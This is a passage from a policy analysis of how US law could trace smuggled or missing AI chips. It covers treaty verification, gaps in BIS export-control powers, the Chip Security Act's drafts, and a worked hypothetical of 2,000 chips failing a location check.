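Chips already in circulation would be harder to cover, and Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably been smuggled into China. Under their timetable, monitoring would cover clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for clusters between 16 and 100, although the draft treaty sets a deadline of 120 days for all of them. The draft would need a longer deadline to keep most countries from being in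 breach from the fourth month.

Governments would compare sales records with the register, interview technicians and run sting operations against smugglers. They would also look for unusual electricity use, and might visit aluminium smelters to check that nobody had turned one into a data centre. Electricity use is the closest equivalent to the radiation that helps inspectors find nuclear material, but it reveals only large sites with the power on. Chips in storage draw no power, and forty servers draw about 0.4 megawatts, including cooling, which wouldn't stand out in an industrial district.

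Inside declared sites, inspectors could borrow more directly from the IAEA, which has over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. Ansari argues that chip security should likewise aim to make tampering evident, because no design will be completely tamper-proof. A seal on a server rack would be useful even if it didn't stop a thief, because an inspector who found it broken would know to count the chips.

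#### Who could block an inspection

The draft's challenge inspections would be faster than those for chemical weapons. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, and officials could inspect any person or vehicle leaving the site during that time. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues would instead require consensus on an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own sites, and the country under inspection would also have to approve the inspectors. These terms may be needed to get both countries to sign, but they leave the weakest check on the two countries with the most chips.

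The draft relies on intelligence to make up for this. Both countries would run their own verification programmes and receive everything the technical body learned. If one found credible evidence of forbidden work, it could use sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or a military strike. A government that merely couldn't find 5,000 chips would have no safe way to force the other to account for them, so it would probably have to accept the uncertainty.

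#### Chips lose value quickly

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a gap in North Korea's plutonium records from 1990 is still worth investigating. An AI chip is typically useful for only a few years. If it loses 30 percent of its value each year, an investigator who finds it after three years recovers about a third of its original value.

Fast answers therefore matter more in chip cases than in nuclear ones. The 24-hour deadline for gun traces is a better model than a treaty search that takes two years. Obsolescence also lets a regulator eventually drop old chips from its records, which nuclear inspectors can't do with plutonium. But it shouldn't drop them too early. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, and the Tampa defendants allegedly still found buyers in China for 400 of them years later.

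## What export-control powers leave out, and a statute to fill the gaps

Congress wrote ECRA to control what leaves the country, so BIS has much weaker powers over chips that are still in the United States or whose location is unknown. For example, a US data centre that loses 400 AI chips has no general duty to tell BIS, whereas a gun dealer has to report a stolen pistol within 48 hours, even if nobody plans to take it abroad.

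### Where BIS's powers stop

The EAR apply to every AI chip in the United States, but they impose almost no requirements on an owner who keeps a chip or sells it to another American company. A California distributor can sell 50 servers to a buyer in Texas without a licence, unless it knows that the buyer plans to export them illegally. BIS's inspection rule doesn't seem to cover chips that stay in the country. BIS can subpoena records of domestic sales, but only as part of an inquiry into possible exports.

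Smuggling often starts with a domestic sale, as it allegedly did in Operation Gatekeeper. The suppliers of Hao Global, the Texas shell company in that case, had no duty to tell BIS that a firm with virtually no assets was buying AI chips in bulk.

BIS also has no general right to be told about losses. It can require loss reports as a licence condition, and data centres with special pre-approved status report on their inventory twice a year. No one else has to report. The owner of the Ohio data centre would probably call the police and an insurer, but neither has to tell BIS.

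Finally, owners don't have to prove that they still have their chips. Suppose BIS hears a rumour about the 400 chips and asks the Ohio company where they are, and the company says it scrapped them. BIS then has to show that the answer is false. Missing paperwork wouldn't show that, because no rule required the company to record the scrapping. Under a duty to account for chips, the company would have a deadline to show the chips, name the buyer or produce a certificate of destruction. Missing the deadline would be a civil violation, so BIS could fine the company without first finding the chips in China. Prosecutors would still have to prove any smuggling charge.

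A legal duty to keep these records would also help investigators get them from traders who do business in their own names. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court ruled that a fruit wholesaler couldn't use the privilege against self-incrimination to withhold sales records, because wartime price controls required him to keep them for a regulatory purpose. A sole trader in AI chips can now make the same objection with more success for purely domestic sales, because part 762 doesn't cover them.

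### The Chip Security Act

The *Chip Security Act* is the bill that comes closest to filling these gaps. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025 as a short and fairly strict bill. An August version doubled the main deadline to a year but kept the location verification requirement (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). In June 2026 Huizenga offered a much longer and looser text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

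| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for Commerce to impose requirements | 180 days | One year |
| What exported chips need | Location verification | Any mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has diverted the chip |
| Who reports problems | Licence holders, who must do so "promptly" | Commerce decides, if it requires reports at all |
| What triggers a report | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | A failed check, including one caused by tampering |
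| Who supplies information for the record | Licence holders | Anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards, oversees, distributes or exports the chips |
| Chips in the United States | No explicit exclusion | Excluded |
| Waiver | None | Commerce can waive any requirement |

#### The duty to report

The 2025 bill had a narrow reporting requirement. A licence holder had to tell BIS if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place. If a chip stopped replying, the holder could reasonably say it had no information about the chip's location and report nothing.

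The June amendment covers that case. It applies when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted, so 2,000 silent chips would count. But the amendment says only that Commerce's final rule "may include" this requirement, so Commerce could leave it out without using the waiver or explaining why. The amendment also sensibly allows companies "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism, but it doesn't define the term, which could mean a day or three months.

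Commerce could also choose the type of check, whether site audits, location verification or periodic statements by an American company that it can account for all its chips. These statements are the closest the amendment comes to requiring companies to prove possession. They would come from the company BIS is supposed to be checking, although a false statement would violate ECRA.

The March 2026 committee version, which Rehman quotes, directed Commerce to require reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment instead requires it to the extent consistent with recommendations that Commerce itself would write in the first 210 days. A reluctant department could therefore limit its own obligations by recommending very little. Rehman also suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines, which is a guess, but a plausible one given that the chip industry's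 trade association opposed the bill.

#### Verifying, recording and demanding information

Both versions would let Commerce verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate". Neither mentions entering a building, despite that broad wording. BIS would still need the host country's consent abroad.

Both the 2025 bill and the June amendment would also let Commerce, but not require it to, keep a record of each chip's location and current user, which would amount to a chip registry. The June amendment would give Commerce far better power to collect this information. Under the 2025 bill, Commerce could question only companies with a licence or another authorisation. The amendment adds distributors, manufacturers and the people who guard or oversee the chips. This probably includes a data-centre operator, but not the bank that paid for the order.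 Commerce wouldn't need to suspect anyone before asking.

The amendment exempts companies that only fabricate chips, such as TSMC, from the security-mechanism requirements, but its information power expressly covers people involved in manufacture. Commerce could therefore still ask TSMC for its production totals and check the registry against them.

Violating the amendment would count as violating ECRA and carry the same fines and prison terms. Commerce would also have to keep companies' information confidential under ECRA's rules. One drawback is that the amendment copies ECRA's exemption from ordinary judicial review, so a company that thought Commerce had misused these powers would have as little chance in court as FedEx did.

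#### Chips in the United States

The June amendment says that nothing in it may be construed to "direct" Commerce to apply its requirements to chips in the United States. Read very literally, this only means that Congress isn't ordering Commerce to cover those chips. A bold Commerce lawyer might argue that the department could still list them in its record, because the sentence creating the record doesn't mention exports.

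That argument would probably fail. The power to demand information covers only chips "being exported", so Commerce would have a registry of American chips but couldn't make anyone fill it in. Judges would also see that Congress had singled out domestic chips for an exception.

The exclusion leaves the Gatekeeper route open. A smuggler who buys servers in Texas and exports them labeled as "adapters" won't add a security mechanism first. Nvidia may build the software into all its chips anyway, but an American owner wouldn't have to switch it on or report that a chip had stopped responding.

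Chips already abroad would also be partly outside the system. The amendment applies to chips that somebody exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, so a server that has sat in a Malaysian rack since 2025 would come under it only when somebody moved or sold it. Someone who did so secretly would be unlikely to request a location check first.

#### Where the bill stands

The Chip Security Act is now part of the annual defence bill. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version would probably include it and two other chip bills. Representative Mike Rogers released the negotiated text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 8 December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that this text includes the Act and that Congress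 is on track to pass the bill within days. Nvidia successfully lobbied against a similar measure last year, with the White House's support, but lawmakers in both parties have become much less sympathetic since Jensen Huang's testimony.

As of 9 December 2026, the Act is not law. The House could vote on it that week, but it would still need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips. A South Korean newspaper report, 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), says exported data-centre chips would have to include a security mechanism to check for diversion. Neither article says whether companies must report failed checks or whether the exclusion of American chips survived. Those two points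 matter most to an investigator, so anyone relying on the June wording should compare it with the final text.

The rest of the package would give investigators some useful records. Large-scale remote rental of chips to companies from China and other countries of concern would need a licence, and the application should identify the customer to BIS. Commerce would have to send Congress its proposed approvals for lower-powered chips at least 15 days in advance. It would also have to refuse every licence for chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. If a Chinese company were found with a Blackwell chip during that time, it would be much harder to explain the chip as a lawful sale.

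### The frontier-AI bills

Congress is also considering three proposals to regulate the most capable AI models: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. These powers would apply to models and their developers, and would not include the power to trace a missing server.

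The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, who might notice if a thousand chips were missing. But the known smuggling cases mostly involve resellers, brokers and shell companies, which don't develop frontier models and wouldn't have an evaluator.

The new regulator would still have good reason to want chip records. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and a developer could more easily evade such a limit with 20,000 chips that nobody knew about. Since all three bills put the regulator in the same department as BIS, Congress could give BIS the job of finding hardware and require it to share what it learns. That would be cheaper than building a second team of chip inspectors.

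### A hypothetical: 2,000 chips fail a location check

The following case and its deadlines are invented. An American server maker has a BIS licence to sell 250 servers, each with eight chips, to a Malaysian data-centre company. The servers cost $300,000 each, or $75 million in total. The buyer has another 100 servers on order. The licence requires the seller to check every chip's location once a day and the buyer to admit inspectors. One Monday, all 2,000 chips fail the check.

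| Step | Trigger | Deadline | Power today | What a statute would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | At least 100 chips at one site fail for 24 hours | Next business day, with a full report in 14 days | A licence condition, if BIS included one | A duty on sellers and holders, with or without a licence |
| Preservation | The notice | Immediately, for 180 days | BIS can ask, which protects the export records it names | An automatic duty that also covers access logs and camera footage |
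| Records demand | No proven explanation two days after the notice | 24 hours for serial numbers, five business days for the rest | A subpoena, which BIS may have to enforce in court | Fixed deadlines, a court hearing within ten days and an American agent for foreign buyers |
| Inspection | The records don't account for every chip | Within seven days of the records arriving | An end-use check, with Malaysia's consent | A duty to prove possession, and inspection warrants for American sites |
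| Hold on new shipments | A refusal, or more than 1 percent of the chips unaccounted for after inspection | Same day, with a review in ten business days | An "is informed" letter, if BIS chooses to send one | An automatic hold with an independent review |
| Criminal referral | Evidence of a knowing false statement or deliberate diversion | Ten business days after BIS gets the evidence | BIS can refer the case whenever it likes | A written decision, and a duty to keep tracing the chips |

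#### Notice and preservation

When a company's chips all stop responding to checks, the most likely explanation is a network fault. A new firewall can block every check at once, and the company's engineers will usually fix that within a day. The notice period should therefore start after 24 hours without a response, so that the company doesn't have to file anything for a fault it fixes quickly.

The timing of the failures may suggest their cause. If all 2,000 chips went silent in the same second, someone probably changed a network setting. If they went silent in groups of eight, ten minutes apart, someone may have been unplugging servers, and removing all 250 at that pace would take almost 42 hours. A daily check would be too infrequent to show this timing, but the data centre's own power and network logs might.

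Those logs are a good reason to make preservation automatic. Many security systems record over camera footage after about a month. A request from BIS protects export records, but loading-dock footage may not count as an export record. Federal law lets investigators require providers of computing or communications services to preserve customer data for 90 days, renewable once. Neither power helps much if BIS learns of the problem in the sixth week, because the footage may already be gone.

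Speed matters because the servers are easy to move. All 250 weigh about 32.5 tonnes, and a large cargo plane can carry roughly 100 tonnes, so they could reach Hong Kong on one flight before the seller's notice was due.

#### The records demand

Suppose the Malaysian company replies that it is "upgrading the network" but provides no evidence. On Friday, BIS asks the American server maker for the build records. A 24-hour deadline is reasonable because gun makers and dealers already answer trace requests that quickly. BIS also asks the buyer for its receiving log, rack inventory, repair records and customer contracts.

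BIS could subpoena the server maker today, but a subpoena mailed to the buyer in Malaysia would probably be unenforceable. A statute could require any foreign company that wants American AI chips to appoint an agent in the United States to receive subpoenas, and to accept the jurisdiction of American courts. Federal safety law already requires foreign carmakers to appoint such an agent. A judge still couldn't send marshals into a Malaysian office, but the buyer could no longer argue that BIS had never properly served it.

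Under *Patel*, the recipient must also be able to object before it faces a penalty. A company that files an objection within the five days should therefore face no fines until a judge rules, as long as it preserves the records.

#### The inspection

The buyer's papers list all 2,000 chips as present, but the chips still aren't responding, so BIS asks for a visit and Malaysia agrees. Using the sampling formula from the section on detection, the inspectors can first check about 29 serial numbers. If all 29 chips are there, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 10 percent of the 2,000 are missing. To lower that limit to 1 percent, they must check about 277 chips, which takes less than five hours at a minute each. They also need to power the chips on and test their cryptographic identities.

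Suppose 50 of the servers, with their 400 chips, have been replaced by old machines with copied labels. A random sample of 29 would have well under a 1 percent chance of missing all the replacements. The buyer would then have to account for 400 specific serial numbers. Under a duty to prove possession, it would be in breach if it couldn't, and BIS could fine it.

#### The hold and the referral

BIS then stops shipment of the other 100 servers. It could do this today, but an automatic hold would mean no official had to decide whether to upset a large customer. The buyer could ask for a review by someone who hadn't ordered the hold. If the buyer produced evidence within ten business days that the 50 servers were being repaired in Singapore, shipments would resume.

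If investigators find an email in which the site manager tells staff to copy the labels, they have evidence of a crime, and BIS refers the case to the Justice Department. A referral can lead BIS to stop its own work, as the dispute over Megaspeed shows, and no general deadline currently applies to such a pause. A statute could require prosecutors to request any pause in writing, limit it to 60 days at a time and exempt work needed to find the chips.

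If each step took most of its allotted time, BIS would reach the referral in about a month. The 400 chips would probably be in China by then, and BIS would be unlikely to get them back. But it would know their serial numbers and who replaced them, and it would have stopped the same buyer from getting another 800 chips.

#### The same loss in Virginia

Now suppose the 2,000 chips were in Virginia, where their owner bought them from a domestic distributor. The owner wouldn't need a licence, so no licence condition would require it to notify BIS of the loss. BIS might learn of the loss only from a tip. It could subpoena the distributor if it suspected an export, but it probably couldn't get an inspection warrant for the data centre. BIS also has no ordinary power to stop an American distributor from delivering another 100 servers to an American customer.

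A domestic statute would need to start with the sale. It could require sellers to report any customer that buys more than 100 data-centre chips in a year, adding up smaller orders so that a smuggler couldn't stay below the threshold by buying 96 at a time. Owners above that threshold would have to report large losses and account for particular chips when BIS asked. The statute would also authorise warrants to inspect their sites.

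The hold needs more care when it applies to an American company. Stopping a foreign company's next export is a normal use of export controls, but cutting off an American company from domestic suppliers could put it out of business. BIS should have to convince a judge within a few days that the hold is justified, using evidence about that company's missing chips.

### Objections

#### Cost and feasibility

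In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a group representing American chip companies, including Nvidia, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the Act, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine.

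Nvidia's own Fleet Intelligence tool is much better evidence that the basic check works than one congressman's memory of a conversation. It is still fair to call the check "untested" against smugglers who are trying to defeat it. The June amendment allows for that uncertainty by letting Commerce use audits instead and by not directing it to require new hardware.

The larger burden could be on BIS's time. If 2 percent of chips are silent in a given week for ordinary reasons, a rule that covered every silent chip would produce 20,000 alerts a week for every million chips. The 100-chip threshold and the 24-hour delay make the workload far smaller. If 300 sites each had one long outage a year, BIS would get about six notices a week. At half a day each, they would take 150 working days a year, less than the work of one full-time analyst. If one notice in 20 led to an inspection, BIS would make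 15 more visits a year, less than 1 percent of the end-use checks it made in fiscal 2025. Smugglers could remove 99 chips at a time to stay under the threshold, so the rule should also add up failures at the same site over several months.

#### Trade secrets and surveillance

A registry would show how many chips each company has, where it keeps them and when it is expanding, which would be valuable information to competitors. ECRA's confidentiality rules would help protect it, and federal employees can already go to prison for leaking trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets that a company supplied under a promise of confidentiality.

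None of this stops hackers. In 2023, hackers based in China got into the email account of Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, whose department was writing the chip controls. A complete record of where the world's AI chips are would be a more attractive target than her email. This is a good reason to leave detailed records with sellers, as ATF's search system does with gun dealers, and to keep only each owner's totals centrally.

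Surveillance is a separate worry, about what people do with the chips. A timing check doesn't show that. The 2025 bill would have required Commerce to study ways to check what a chip is computing ("workload verification") and ways to alter illegally acquired chips. The June amendment dropped both topics and states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch.

A statute should forbid officials from using location data for anything except tracing chips. It should also cover only data-centre chips, as the June amendment does, so that BIS doesn't compile a list of people who own gaming computers. Records of who rents computing power are more sensitive than serial numbers, so BIS should have to demand them separately.

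#### Foreign distrust

China's embassy condemned the three chip bills in July for threatening "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Its statement doesn't make a specific case against tracking. China's internet regulator gave a more concrete warning in July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

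China would object to almost any effective control on smuggling, so its complaint shouldn't count for much. The concerns of buyers in allied countries matter more. A bank in Seoul may reasonably wonder what else the American software reports, and whether a future administration could use it to switch the chips off. Nvidia could publish the code for outside experts to check and let buyers use a landmark server in their own country. Wary buyers could also choose regular audits instead of the software.

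These measures would probably satisfy most companies as long as American chips stay clearly better than Chinese ones. They won't satisfy a government that doesn't trust Washington, and American chipmakers may lose some sales. The loss is hard to estimate because nobody has yet sold chips under a compulsory tracking law.

#### Political interference

An official could stop an investigation to protect a favoured company, or stop shipments to punish a disfavoured one. The Megaspeed inquiry has made the first danger obvious. Automatic deadlines would reduce both dangers, because BIS would have to act on a failed check whoever the customer was. BIS could also log every contact from a company under investigation and give the log to the department's inspector general.

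The June amendment is weak on this point. Before Commerce can waive a requirement, it has to find that the security mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that its other powers haven't dealt with the competition from foreign chips. It also has to send Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days in advance. An honest official would find these conditions fairly hard to meet. But Congress wouldn't have to approve the waiver, and the exemption from judicial review would make a dishonest finding very hard to challenge. A better statute would let courts review waivers and long holds under the ordinary rules, using secret evidence where necessary.

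#### Fishing expeditions

In the hypothetical, BIS makes a very narrow demand, for records about 2,000 listed serial numbers at one site, after a failed check that anyone can verify. Companies have more reason to worry about the June amendment's information power, because Commerce could use it at any time, against almost anyone in the export chain, without a failed check or suspicion.

The government can lawfully require routine reports. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks report large domestic cash transactions, even though most of them were innocent. Congress could require chip sellers to report large sales in the same way. It should list the facts they have to report, such as the serial number, buyer and delivery address, and require officials to use a subpoena to get anything more. If BIS wanted a distributor's emails, it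 would have to explain to the distributor, and perhaps to a judge, what it was investigating.
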